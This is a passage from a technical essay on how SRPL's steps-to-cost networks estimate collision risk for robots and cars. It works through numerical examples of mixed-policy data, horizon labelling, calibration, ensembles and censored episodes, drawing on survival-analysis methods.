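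This matters for SRPL because Mani and colleagues don't specify a single policy. They train on the agent's recent experience, which comes from many successive versions of its policy. They explain that in a small environment with discrete states, this amounts to counting how often each number of steps occurred in that experience. Suppose half the visits to cell 1 came from the 0.25 policy and half from the 0.75 policy. The four-step risk in the data is then 0.594, which is wrong for both policies.

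Such a blend also does not satisfy the recursion. The average of f_3(1) over the two policies is 0.094. Multiplying the average chance of moving from cell 1 to cell 2 (0.5) by the average of f_2(2) (0.313) gives 0.156 instead. The values differ because a robot that has survived its first step from cell 1 is probably following the more cautious policy, and the separate averages ignore this.

Mani and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They write that a representation trained on all past experience would eventually become irrelevant to the current policy, so they discard the oldest data. Li and colleagues face the same problem and define their survival mass for the mixture of behaviour in the stored data.

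### Are some states dangerous whatever the agent does?

The blend would do little harm if risk depended mostly on the state. Mani and colleagues argue that it often does. For example, they consider a car in the wrong lane of a two-lane road unsafe regardless of the policy.

I doubt that this holds for the probabilities themselves.

Suppose a car in the wrong lane has a 2% chance of a head-on collision at each step. A driver who pulls back within three steps runs a total risk of about 6%, while one who stays for 40 steps runs a risk of about 55%. The wrong lane is dangerous for both drivers, but their distributions of T are very different.

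It is fairer to judge a cell by the lowest risk that any policy can achieve there. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, and the robot slides opposite to its chosen direction 25% of the time. If it always tries to move away from cell 0, its risk is given by the 0.25 row of the table, and if it always heads for cell 0, by the 0.75 row. No policy can bring the four-step risk in cell 1 below 0.297, so some of the danger comes from the cell itself. In cell 3, the risk ranges from 0.027 to 0.527 depending on the policy, so nearly all of it comes from the robot's behaviour.

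The claim holds up better as a ranking of states by risk. A robot in cell 2 has to pass through cell 1 to reach cell 0, so under any one policy its risk within a given number of steps is never higher than that of a robot in cell 1. This may be enough for SRPL, since a policy network can learn to respond to risk estimates that are too high or too low, as long as riskier states consistently get higher estimates. But a change of policy can reverse the ranking. If both ends of a corridor are unsafe, the left side is more dangerous than the right under a policy that always goes left, and less dangerous under one that always goes right.

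Mani and colleagues give the clearest example of danger under any policy in their list of limitations. An agent at the start of a long one-way track to an unsafe state will reach that state whatever it does, but their representation would show the starting state as low risk because the cost is so many steps away.

### The double meaning of the last entry

Mani and colleagues define the safety representation as a function

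$$\mathfrak{S}: \mathcal{S} \to \Delta^{H_s}$$

from states to a probability simplex over the safety horizon H_s. A probability simplex is the set of all lists of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, and here each list has H_s entries. Entry t is the probability of entering an unsafe state in exactly t steps, for t from 1 to H_s.

The probabilities f_1 to f_(H_s) usually add up to less than 1, because the cost may come after step H_s or never. Mani and colleagues therefore add the probability that the agent stays safe throughout the horizon to the last entry. With H_s = 4, a state where a collision is certain at step 4 and a state where no collision can ever happen both get the list (0, 0, 0, 1).

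In the corridor, cell 2 gets (0, 0.0625, 0, 0.9375). The last number combines a 0.0234 chance of a cost at step 4 with a 0.9141 chance of no cost in four steps. It equals S_3, the probability of no cost in the first three steps, so the list correctly describes the distribution for a horizon one step shorter than stated. For a horizon of 80 steps, the difference hardly matters.

Grouping steps into bins loses more information. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) describes a labelling procedure for SRPL that puts late costs and the absence of any cost in the same last bin. With a horizon of 80 and four steps per bin, that bin covers everything from step 76 onwards. The procedure also gives the label 0 to a state with a cost, so the first bin would combine a collision happening now with one that is up to three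 steps away.

One extra outcome solves the problem at the end of the horizon. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks*, use m + 1 outcomes for m time points, where the additional one means "later than the last time point":

$$\sum_{k=1}^{H_s} f_k(s) + S_{H_s}(s) = 1$$

The distribution for cell 2 is then (0, 0.0625, 0, 0.0234, 0.9141), and the certain collision at step 4 can be distinguished from perfect safety. Kvamme and Borgan point out that DeepHit, an earlier neural network for survival analysis, could not represent survival past its last time point either.

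Another solution is to predict hazards. They don't have to add up to 1, so H_s of them are enough, and the product of the terms 1 − h_k gives the probability of no cost within the horizon. *ChronoSRL* (2026), a method for learning to reach goals, uses one hazard per step and a separate probability that the robot is already at the goal. This distinguishes being at the goal now from reaching it at step k and from not reaching it within the window.

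### Severity and repeated costs

Even a perfect distribution of T contains no information about how bad the cost will be. Mani and colleagues use a cost of 0 or 1 and say that they do not consider degrees of safety. They add that the nuances of harm in real settings are hard to capture with most safe reinforcement learning methods, including their own.

Assigning larger costs to worse events would not be enough to make the labels reflect severity. Keswani and Bhattacharyya assign a cost of 2 both to crashing into a vehicle or pedestrian and to leaving the road, and their labels depend only on whether the cost is above zero. Raising the cost of hitting a pedestrian to 1,000 would not change the labels for the same drive.

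A designer could instead predict a separate distribution for each kind of event. Survival analysis has methods for this, called competing risks methods, and Chen describes how they estimate which event will come first and when. The probabilities of a crash and of leaving the road at step k would then add up to f_k, provided the two never happen at once. The prediction would still cover only the first event, so a car that leaves the road at step 2 and hits a pedestrian at step 5 would be counted only as leaving the road.

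Where costs can recur, as in the Safety Gym tasks, T also leaves out every cost after the first, because the recursion never uses what happens after the robot enters an unsafe state. The agent gets a new prediction at every step, so a high f_1 can indicate that another cost is coming while the agent is in a hazard zone. By then, it is too late to avoid entering the zone.

Goal-reaching methods can have the same limitation. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a method based only on the first arrival time doesn't account for what the robot does after it arrives, and that minimizing this time typically leads to controls that jump between extremes. To address this, it redefines the event so that the robot has to match several goals in a row. For costs, T could similarly be the time to a run of consecutive steps in a hazard zone, such as five, but this would ignore brief violations.

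*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) lets later costs count by having each cost lower the probability of survival without reducing it to zero. In the main version, a cost c multiplies the probability of continuing by e^(−λc), where λ sets the severity of the effect. The method then averages the resulting survival probability over time with discounted weights. But the paper shows that this average can stay fixed while the expected total cost grows without limit, even in a problem with two states and two actions. Once the accumulated cost is large, the survival probability is close to zero, and further costs barely change it.

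They identify one case in which the average survival determines the expected total cost. If the cost accumulated by a random time, drawn with the same discounted weights, is exponentially distributed with mean J, then the average survival is 1/(1 + λJ), which can be solved for J. The costs of a robot that usually avoids the hazards but occasionally gets stuck in one for a hundred steps would not fit that distribution.

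## Training a network to predict the steps

The recursion in the previous section needs the environment's transition probabilities, which an agent in a new environment doesn't have. SRPL therefore estimates the distribution from the agent's own trajectories. Its **steps-to-cost (S2C) model** is a neural network that takes a state and outputs one probability for each bin of steps to cost. Training it is ordinary supervised classification, but nobody has to label the data because the algorithm can count how many steps each state was from the next cost once an episode is over.

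### Labelling an episode

Keswani and Bhattacharyya give the labelling procedure line by line. After each episode, the algorithm goes through the states from last to first, which lets it label them all in one pass. It keeps track of the position of the nearest later cost. A state with a cost gets the label 0, and any other state gets its distance to that position, capped at the safety horizon H_s.

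Suppose an episode has 11 states, s₀ to s₁₀, and the robot is inside a hazard zone at s₇ and s₈. With a horizon of 6 and two steps per bin, the labels are:

| State | Cost | Steps to cost | Capped label | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 0 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| s₁ | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| s₂ | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| s₃ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| s₄ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| s₅ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| s₆ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s₇ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
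| s₈ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s₉ | 0 | none seen | 6 | 3 |
| s₁₀ | 0 | none seen | 6 | 3 |

The pass starts at s₁₀. No cost has come up yet, so s₁₀ and s₉ get the maximum label of 6, although the robot might have entered another zone just after the episode ended. The label is 0 at s₈ and s₇, then rises by one with each earlier state until it reaches 6. To find the bin, the algorithm divides the label by the bin width and rounds down. Any result beyond the last bin goes into the last bin. The algorithm then stores each state with its bin number in a buffer.

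The labels for s₇ and s₈ depend on whether T counts from the current step or the next one. If it counts from the next step, as in the previous section, s₇ has T = 1 because s₈ also has a cost, and s₈ belongs in the last bin because no cost follows it. Mani and colleagues define the label as the number of actions before the agent encounters an unsafe state, so a state that is already unsafe could have the label 0. But their loss has terms only for 1 to H_s steps, so taken literally, a state with the label 0 would contribute nothing to training. The choice matters mainly in tasks where the episode continues after a cost, such as those in Safety Gym.

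### From labels to probabilities

The S2C model ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the model gives bin j the probability q_j(s) and the label is bin y, the loss for that example is the **cross-entropy**:

$$L = -\log q_y(s)$$

A prediction of 0.5 for the correct bin gives a loss of 0.69, and a prediction of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0.

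Each label names a single bin, but over many visits the loss pushes the outputs toward the right frequencies. If a fraction p_j of the visits to a state have the label j, the average loss is

$$-\sum_j p_j \log q_j = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j + \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if q_j equals p_j for every bin. If 3 out of 10 visits fall in the first bin and 7 in the last, the best outputs are 0.3 and 0.7, which give an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for an even split between the two bins. A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so the network has to pool similar states.

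This loss does not depend on the order of the bins. If the cost came in the first bin, a model that put 90% on the second bin gets the same loss as one that put 90% on the last, as long as both gave the first bin the same probability. But for a robot, the first mistake means a slightly late warning, while the second means practically no warning.

The S2C model also does not use the recursion. Every label comes from a completed trajectory, so errors in the model's predictions cannot enter its targets, as they can in methods that learn from the relation between consecutive states. However, the labels are noisier, because one lucky escape changes the labels of many earlier states.

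### Network size and update schedule

The network is small. Mani and colleagues give it the same architecture as the policy, usually two hidden layers of 64 units, with 20 outputs for the Safety Gym tasks and 10 for the other tasks. Keswani and Bhattacharyya use hidden layers of 256, 256 and 128 units and 30 outputs for driving. They report an average of 52 milliseconds per prediction, which they consider minimal, but this would take up about half the available time in a car that makes ten decisions a second.

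Mani and colleagues chose different training settings for the two families of algorithm:

| Setting | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Where the labels go | A separate first-in, first-out buffer | The algorithm's own replay buffer |
| S2C update interval | 100 | 20,000 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |

On-policy algorithms need the separate buffer because they normally discard their data after each policy update. Each S2C update uses a batch of 5,000 labelled states in Safety Gym and 512 elsewhere.

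The paper gives no unit for the update intervals, but they are presumably environment steps. If so, the S2C model gets only about 100 updates in the off-policy runs, which last 2 million steps. The on-policy model gets 200 times as many updates, but its learning rate is 100 to 1,000 times smaller. If each update adjusts the weights once, the weights of both models could move a similar total amount over a given number of steps, with the off-policy model making fewer, larger changes.

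### Keeping the policy's input stable

Mani and colleagues found that frequent S2C updates badly destabilized off-policy training. They think this happens because the policy changes very often in these algorithms, whereas an on-policy algorithm keeps its policy fixed while collecting data.

One likely mechanism is that the policy and value networks take the S2C output as part of their input. Suppose a value network has learned to subtract ten times the probability in the first bin. If an S2C update raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.4 for some state, the state's estimated value drops by 2, although the environment has not changed. Off-policy algorithms typically compute their training targets from the estimated value of the next state, so the drop spreads to earlier states. The policy changes in response, which changes the S2C model's training data and therefore its next output.

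DQN has a similar problem, since its network's targets come from the network's own estimates. The standard remedy is to compute the targets with a target network, a copy that stays fixed for many steps before it receives the latest weights. Mani and colleagues compare this to their slow off-policy schedule, in which the S2C model stays fixed during thousands of policy updates. Keswani and Bhattacharyya use an actual copy, even though all their algorithms are on-policy. They train one S2C model after every episode, while the copy feeds the policy and periodically receives the new weights.

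With a copy, the original can keep learning between refreshes. But in both designs the policy uses a somewhat outdated forecast, and its input still jumps at each refresh. Neither paper shows results for different intervals, so it is unclear how slow the updates need to be.

### Current data or old data

Old data can also make the forecast outdated. The distribution of T is defined for a single policy, which suggests training only on trajectories from the current one. But then the agent would need many new trajectories after every policy change, including some with collisions. Mani and colleagues reject this as inefficient and unsafe, and as particularly infeasible for off-policy algorithms that update the policy at every step. Old data cover much more of the room, including approaches to hazards that the agent now avoids, but they record what earlier policies did next.

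They compromise with a fixed-size buffer of recent experience from several policies. Keswani and Bhattacharyya instead say their buffer lets the model learn from the entire history of safety-relevant experience. Neither paper gives the size of its buffer, which determines how many past policies the buffer covers.

As in the corridor, pooling data from two policies gives a risk estimate that is wrong for both. Suppose half the visits to a state come from an early policy that incurs a cost within the horizon 60% of the time, and half from a later policy that does so 10% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest at a prediction of 35%, so the model will output 35%. This average depends on each policy's share of the visits to that state, which may differ from its share of the buffer. If the early policy visited the state three times as often as the later one, the output would be 47.5%. The output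 falls toward 10% as the buffer discards the early policy's visits, but it is still 15% when they make up a tenth of the total.

Agents usually become safer with training, so the blend will tend to overstate the risk. Li and colleagues observe that in failure-prone tasks, replay buffers fill early in training with short trajectories that end in failure. An S2C model trained on these would predict high risks just when SRPL is supposed to prevent overcaution. The blend can also understate the risk, for example when the agent starts taking a shortcut between two hazard zones and the older data reflect its more cautious behavior.

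The state sometimes contains clues about which policy produced it. If the early policy drove fast and the later one drives slowly, the network can learn a 60% risk at high speed and a 10% risk at low speed without blending the two. Blending is worst when two policies reach the same state and then do different things. It may also matter less than coverage, since Mani and colleagues got better results with the mixture than with current-policy data.

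### Randomness and ignorance

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness that no amount of data can remove, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models of the environment, aleatoric uncertainty can require control that copes with the randomness, and epistemic uncertainty can be a reason to gather information or restrict what the robot does.

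An S2C output of 35% could mean that the wind blows the robot into a hazard on 35% of visits. It could also be an average of 60% and 10% from two past policies, or an arbitrary result of the network's weights in a state unlike any in the training data. The softmax has no output to indicate missing data, because its probabilities add up to 1 for any input. The policy gets the same number in each case, although it should allow for the wind, disregard how the past policies behaved and be careful in the unfamiliar state. Mani and colleagues note that safe exploration methods commonly keep the agent where epistemic uncertainty is low, but the S2C model provides no measure of it.

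To estimate how uncertain an S2C model's predictions are for lack of data, a designer could train an ensemble of five such models from different random starting weights, perhaps on different samples of the buffer. As *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* explains for models of the environment, the members of an ensemble converge on the same predictions where there are enough data and disagree elsewhere. *BCPPO* (2026), which trains an ensemble of critics for total cost, likewise treats their disagreement as sensitivity to the training data, not randomness in the outcome.

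Some evidence suggests that such disagreement is a useful warning. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found that in the few failures of their pole-balancing system, the critics typically disagreed greatly just before the mistake, which suggested that the safety controller had had little training in those states. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train five networks to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will get through the next H steps without a failure. Their system acts on the average of the most pessimistic 40% of the predictions, which is two of the five.

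The measure of disagreement needs some care. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that the usual choice, the variance across the ensemble's predictions, mixes randomness with lack of knowledge, and it compares entropies instead. For M S2C models, a simple version would be

$$D = \mathrm{Ent}(\bar q) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{Ent}(q^{(m)}), \qquad \mathrm{Ent}(q) = -\sum_j q_j \log_2 q_j$$

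where q̄ is the average of the M distributions. If all five models give a 35% chance of a cost within the horizon and agree on its timing, D is 0. If they give 5%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 80%, the average is again 35%, but D is 0.26 bits when we count only whether a cost comes.

An ensemble wouldn't detect the blend of past policies, because all five models would learn the same 35% from the same buffer. Adding the age of each record to the network's input might help, since the model could then learn how the risk has changed over training.

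Unfamiliar states also aren't always dangerous. *Towards Safe World Models* cautions that if an uncertainty score rises in every unusual scene, it may trigger too many interventions. Ju and colleagues show an example from a version of their system that used a simplified model of the robot's dynamics. On uneven ground, the ensemble's disagreement spiked and the predicted safety fell to about 0.5. The system corrected the robot's actions, although the next state was nearly as safe as the one before. They blame the dynamics model, so the example doesn't test the ensemble in isolation.

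### Rare costs and calibration

A forecast is **calibrated** if events with a predicted probability of p happen about a fraction p of the time. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict from camera images whether a car will stay on its track for the next k frames. They note that standard training leaves neural networks miscalibrated, so they correct the raw scores in a separate step after training. They found calibrated probabilities easier to predict over long horizons than yes-or-no labels, which is encouraging for a model that outputs probabilities.

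Rare costs make calibration harder to achieve and to check. Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 states and 50 well-separated collisions, with a horizon of 80 and four steps per bin. Each collision puts four states into each of the first 19 bins, so each of these bins has 0.2% of the labels and the last bin has 96.2%. A network that ignored the state and always output these percentages would average a loss of 0.27, compared with 3.0 for a uniform guess. Most of the possible reduction in loss comes from learning that costs are rare, which doesn't help the robot avoid them.

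The 200 labels in each early bin also come from only 50 events, and neighbouring states on one path are nearly identical. If the model predicts a 2% risk of collision in one corner of the room, 100 independent visits should produce about two collisions. But zero or five would not be surprising, so the test could hardly distinguish a 2% risk from a 1% or 4% risk.

Ju and colleagues note that failures become infrequent as the policy improves, and that a predictor trained mostly on safe examples can forget the failures it learned earlier. A first-in, first-out buffer can contribute to this forgetting because it discards old collisions as new data arrives. Their method keeps safe and unsafe states in separate buffers and draws 80% of each batch from the unsafe one.

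They say this helps to maintain calibration, but it also distorts the probabilities, as the half-and-half batches of Lipton and colleagues did. If 1% of visited states lead to a failure within the horizon, the sampling multiplies the odds of failure by 4 × 99 = 396. The network would then output about 80% for a state with a true risk of 1%, leaving aside the lower weight they give to more distant failures. A designer could correct for this by dividing the odds by 396, but the right factor changes as the robot improves. The S2C papers describe no such rebalancing, so their models avoid this distortion but have less protection against forgetting.

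Neither Mani and colleagues nor Keswani and Bhattacharyya report the calibration of an S2C model. They judge the model by the reward and cost of the agent that uses it. Keswani and Bhattacharyya cite an experiment by Mani and colleagues as showing that longer horizons and smaller bins improve predictive accuracy, but that experiment measured the agent's success rate and total cost. This gap is common. *EigenSafe* (2025) observes that learned safety critics typically output surrogate scores that do not correspond to the actual probability of staying safe. Ju and colleagues report error rates and how early their warnings come, about 30 steps before a failure on flat ground, but not whether the predicted risks match how often failures occur.

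In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to predict whether a robot's candidate actions will lead to collisions or other failures. They measure its calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by size and averages the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies. Adding a training term for calibration made this error 3.5 times smaller without making the model worse at telling risky actions from safe ones.

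Poor calibration may do little harm in SRPL if the model still ranks the states correctly. It matters more if a designer uses the outputs directly to limit the probability of a cost. A low average calibration error isn't enough for that, because a network can have no calibration error on data like its buffer while outputting the same percentages for every state.

A better test would run the current policy for new episodes, group the states by predicted risk and count how often a cost follows within the horizon in each group. In the earlier example with two policies, a cost would follow the state with a predicted risk of 35% only 10% of the time.

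## Episodes that end before any cost is seen

Some of the labels used to train an S2C model are partly guesses. When an episode has no cost, Mani and colleagues give every state in it the full-horizon label H_s, even if the episode ended before the horizon.

### Labels that reach past the end

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps without a cost and the safety horizon is 40. From state s₆₀ the robot takes exactly 40 more steps, so the label of 40 is correct. From s₉₀ it takes only 10, but the label is still 40. The last 40 states, s₆₁ to s₁₀₀, all have this problem.

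The same thing happens after the last cost of an episode in Keswani and Bhattacharyya's labelling procedure. If the robot enters a hazard zone only at step 85, the 15 states from s₈₆ to s₁₀₀ also get the label 40.

Because the rule counts unobserved steps as safe, it can only make the labels too optimistic. The error is larger where episodes are short. Suppose every step carries a 1% chance of a cost, wherever the robot is, and a cost doesn't end the episode. The true chance of a cost within 40 steps is then 33%, but the labels give a lower figure:

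| Episode length | States with fewer than 40 steps left | Risk within 40 steps according to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | about 4% | 32.5% |
| 100 steps | about 40% | 27% |
| 40 steps | nearly all | 18% |

The error also varies across states. A robot tends to reach the far side of a room late in an episode, so the labels there understate the risk most. This could make the ranking of states by risk wrong, and the ranking probably matters more to SRPL than the exact percentages. Data from early, reckless policies make the estimates overstate the risk, but the two errors would cancel out only by luck.

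### Time limits, goals and failures

Island Navigation is a small grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. In the version that Mani and colleagues use, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, enters the water or has taken 100 steps. Each ending gives different information about the time to a cost.

If the agent enters the water, we know the exact time to the cost for every earlier state. If the time limit ends the episode first, we know only that the cost would have come after the last step. In survival analysis, this is called **censoring**, specifically right-censoring. If the agent reaches the goal, no cost can follow in that episode, so the full-horizon label is correct even for a state two steps from the goal.

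The labelling rule treats an episode the same way whether it ended at the goal or at the time limit, although a simulator can usually show which happened. Medical researchers often have less information. Escobar-Bach and colleagues note that it is hard to tell patients who will never have the event from patients who were not observed for long enough.

A label based on reaching the goal is correct only for the task with that goal. If a delivery robot has to drive on to another address, or a designer reuses the S2C model for a task with a different goal, what happens after the first arrival is again unknown.

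### Counting only the observed steps

The standard remedy is to predict hazards and train each one only on the steps that the agent actually took. If a cost comes τ steps after state s, the model should give a high probability to exactly that outcome, so the loss is

$$-\log f_\tau(s) = -\log h_\tau(s) - \sum_{k=1}^{\tau-1} \log\bigl(1 - h_k(s)\bigr)$$

If the agent takes c steps without a cost and the episode then stops, the model should give a high probability to surviving those c steps, and the loss is

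$$-\log S_c(s) = -\sum_{k=1}^{c} \log\bigl(1 - h_k(s)\bigr)$$

The second sum stops at c, so the example does not affect the hazards after c. The same formula, with c = H_s, applies to a state followed by at least H_s safe steps.

Suppose the agent visits a state 100 times and the horizon is four steps. In 30 visits, the time limit ends the episode after step 1. In 10 visits, a cost occurs at step 2. In the other 60, the agent stays safe through step 4. The simple rule labels 90 visits as safe for the full horizon, so it gives a risk of 10%.

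With the likelihood above, the best estimate of each hazard is the number of costs at that step divided by the number of visits still under observation:

| Step | Visits under observation | Costs | Hazard | Probability of no cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 70 | 10 | 0.143 | 0.857 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.857 |

The estimated risk is 10/70, or about 14%. This amounts to assuming that one in seven of the 30 interrupted visits, or about four, would have led to a cost at step 2.

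Discarding the interrupted visits would also give 10/70 here, but only because no cost came at step 1. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 visits lead to a cost at step 1, the time limit interrupts 30 after that step, and 5 of the remaining 50 lead to a cost at step 2. The hazards are 0.2 and 0.1, so the risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. The simple rule gives 25/100, or 25%, and discarding the interrupted visits gives 25/70, or 36%. The second estimate is too high because discarding removes only visits that had been safe so far.

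An S2C model could use this remedy without switching from a softmax to hazard outputs, provided that one softmax output stands for "no cost within the horizon". For an interrupted visit, the loss would be the negative logarithm of the total probability of all outcomes later than step c.

### When the cut-off depends on the risk

The estimate of 14% relies on the hazard estimate's assumption that, among visits to the same state, the cut-offs are unrelated to the risk. Without this assumption, the true figure could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the 30 interrupted visits would have led to a cost, to 40%, if all of them would have.

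In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring*, Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026) make this assumption for each combination of situation and action. They study outcomes such as how long a patient survives or a customer stays. They criticize the opposite shortcut to the one in SRPL, which is to treat the end of observation as the event. In the example, this shortcut would count all 30 interrupted visits as failures and give a risk of 40%. Their correction divides the share of visits seen to survive by the probability that observation lasted long enough. This gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857, the same survival probability as in the table.

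A fixed time limit seems harmless because it doesn't depend on how much danger a particular robot is in. *SVL* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for robots that learn to reach goals. The argument is weaker for an S2C model because its buffer mixes data from several policies.

Suppose a fast policy and a slow one each visit a state 50 times. The fast one arrives early in the episode, and 15 of its visits lead to a cost at step 2. The slow one arrives with one step left, and 5 of its visits would have led to a cost at step 2 if the episode had continued. The average risk is 20%. The simple rule gives 15%, while the hazard estimate gives 30%, a larger error, because at step 2 it uses data only from the fast policy.

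If a human supervisor stops the robot whenever a collision seems close, the most dangerous visits drop out of the data and the estimated hazard is too low.

The designer should also treat arrivals at a goal separately, counting them as safe for the rest of the horizon. If the 30 visits in the first example had ended at the goal instead of at the time limit, 10% would have been the right answer. Treating them as cut-offs would again give 14%, which estimates the risk if the robot had kept driving after it arrived. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues have the reverse problem, since their event is reaching the goal and a catastrophic failure can prevent it. They say such failures fall outside their censoring assumption and leave them to future work.

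### Learning from the next state

When an episode stops, the data still include the last state the agent reached, and other episodes may have continued from a similar state. Maystre and Russo use this information by training on single transitions, as in temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next.

For a transition from s to s′, the target for the first hazard is 1 if s′ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. If s′ is safe, the targets and weights for the later hazards come from the model's own predictions there:

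$$y_k = h_{k-1}(s'), \qquad w_k = S_{k-2}(s'), \qquad k \ge 2$$

The weight is the predicted probability that the agent has incurred no cost before step k. A single observed step trains the whole distribution. For example, if the hazards at s′ are 0.1 and 0.2, the targets for s at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the weights at steps 2 and 3 are 1 and 0.9.

The algorithm computes all the targets, fits the model to them and repeats. The first round determines the hazard at step 1, the second uses that hazard to determine the hazard at step 2, and so on. With exact transition probabilities and a separate estimate for every state, 40 rounds give the exact distribution over 40 steps, but this is not guaranteed with neural networks.

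This method can handle some cut-offs that are related to risk. Suppose all 30 interrupted visits in the first example ended in a narrow passage. In other episodes that continued from the passage, 30% had a cost at the next step and none had one later. The temporal-difference estimate combines the two groups to give 0.7 × 1/7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 19%, whereas the ordinary hazard estimate remains at 14%. The method works here only because some episodes continued from the passage.

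Since errors in the model's predictions can enter its targets, Maystre and Russo also describe a version with a setting λ between 0 and 1. At 0 it relies on the model's prediction for the next state, and at 1 it uses only observed outcomes, accounting for censoring. They tested both extremes and a model trained only on the first state of each sequence. On simulated random walks and records of patients with liver disease, the next-state method (λ = 0) usually needed fewer sequences and ended with better predictions. It had no significant advantage on a dataset of AIDS patients, which they attribute to those records lacking rich changes over time. The tests were small, with at most a few hundred training sequences, and used a simple statistical model.

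Vargas Vieyra and Frossard adapted the method to neural networks by computing the targets with a slowly updated copy of the network, much as DQN does. This consistently worked better than using targets that changed with every update, and their method outperformed its competitors on datasets with long sequences. *Temporally consistent survival prediction for non-uniform longitudinal data* (Fah, Greiner and Dixon, 2026) extended the approach to patient records with uneven gaps between measurements.

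An S2C model would also have difficulty because its buffer mixes data from different policies. In the corridor example, suppose half the moves from every cell come from the policy that moves toward the unsafe cell with probability 0.25, and half from the policy that does so with probability 0.75. Temporal-difference learning would then estimate the risk for a robot that moves toward the unsafe cell with probability 0.5. In cell 3, this gives a four-step risk of 0.188, while averaging the two policies' outcomes gives 0.277, and neither is the risk of a policy the agent followed.

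Adding the action to the model's input might solve this. Maystre and Russo sketch such a version, with targets that come from the next state and action. If the next action came from the current policy instead of the buffer, old transitions could in principle train a forecast for the current policy. That would address stale data as well as censoring, but the forecast could still be poor for actions that are rare in the buffer.

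### Predicting the time to a goal

Reinforcement learning researchers have so far applied censored hazard models mainly to reaching goals. Survival Value Learning (SVL), the method of Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues, learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the goal, so the value of a state follows directly from the survival function:

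$$V(s,g) = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(T_g > t)$$

T_g is the time to reach goal g, and it equals 0 if the first action reaches the goal. The method treats states the robot visited later in a trajectory as additional goals, which gives many exact arrival times. If a trajectory ends before the robot reaches a chosen goal, the likelihood includes it as a censored example.

To test the values, they trained a policy with two levels, one that picks intermediate goals and one that moves toward them. The closest competitor, HIQL, uses the same kind of policy but learns its values by temporal differences. The success rates, in percent, are averages over four training runs:

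| Task | HIQL | SVL with the same type of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 65 | 74 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 49 | 66 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 12 | 81 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze, short trajectories | 94 | 83 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, short trajectories | 67 | 31 |
| Humanoid, large maze, short trajectories | 28 | 34 |

In the giant humanoid maze, the robot may need 3,000 steps to reach the goal. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues think that temporal-difference errors build up over such distances. The short-trajectory tasks require the agent to combine pieces of different recordings, and next-state predictions should help with that. HIQL did much better than SVL on two of the three such tasks in the table. On a puzzle task, SVL succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 95% for the best competitor.

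These results support the survival approach as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of censoring, because the main comparisons change the entire method of learning values and the ablations vary only the network's depth and the grouping of time steps. Accumulated errors should also be a smaller problem for an S2C model that predicts only a few dozen steps ahead than in a maze that takes thousands of steps.

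*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (SRL), by the same group, extends the method to agents that collect their own data. With a 32-layer network, the version that predicts only the first arrival got a simulated humanoid to its target in every episode, but the robot lunged at the target and fell. When the event required staying at the target for 32 steps in a row, the robot slowed down and stayed there for nearly 600 of 1,000 steps.

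SRL clearly outperformed contrastive reinforcement learning in 7 of 12 environments. The contrastive method learns to tell states that lie on the way to a goal from those that don't. In a maze four times the usual size, SRL succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 30% for the contrastive method. SRL did worse on a hard pushing task, where the robot arm rarely touched the cube while exploring.

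*ChronoSRL* keeps the censored hazard loss and adds a prediction of how long the robot will stay near the goal. After a fall, it counts the rest of the window as time away from the goal, which distinguishes a failure from an ordinary cut-off. It also trains the network to treat goals from other trajectories as at least 1,000 steps away, but leaves those goals out of the hazard loss because no trajectory confirms this guess. On seven standard tasks, it learned faster than SRL and two contrastive methods, and typically matched the best one's final performance in less than a third of the training steps.

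### Censoring in S2C models

Neither Mani and colleagues nor Keswani and Bhattacharyya correct their S2C labels for censoring, and none of the survival papers discussed above tests its method on an S2C model.

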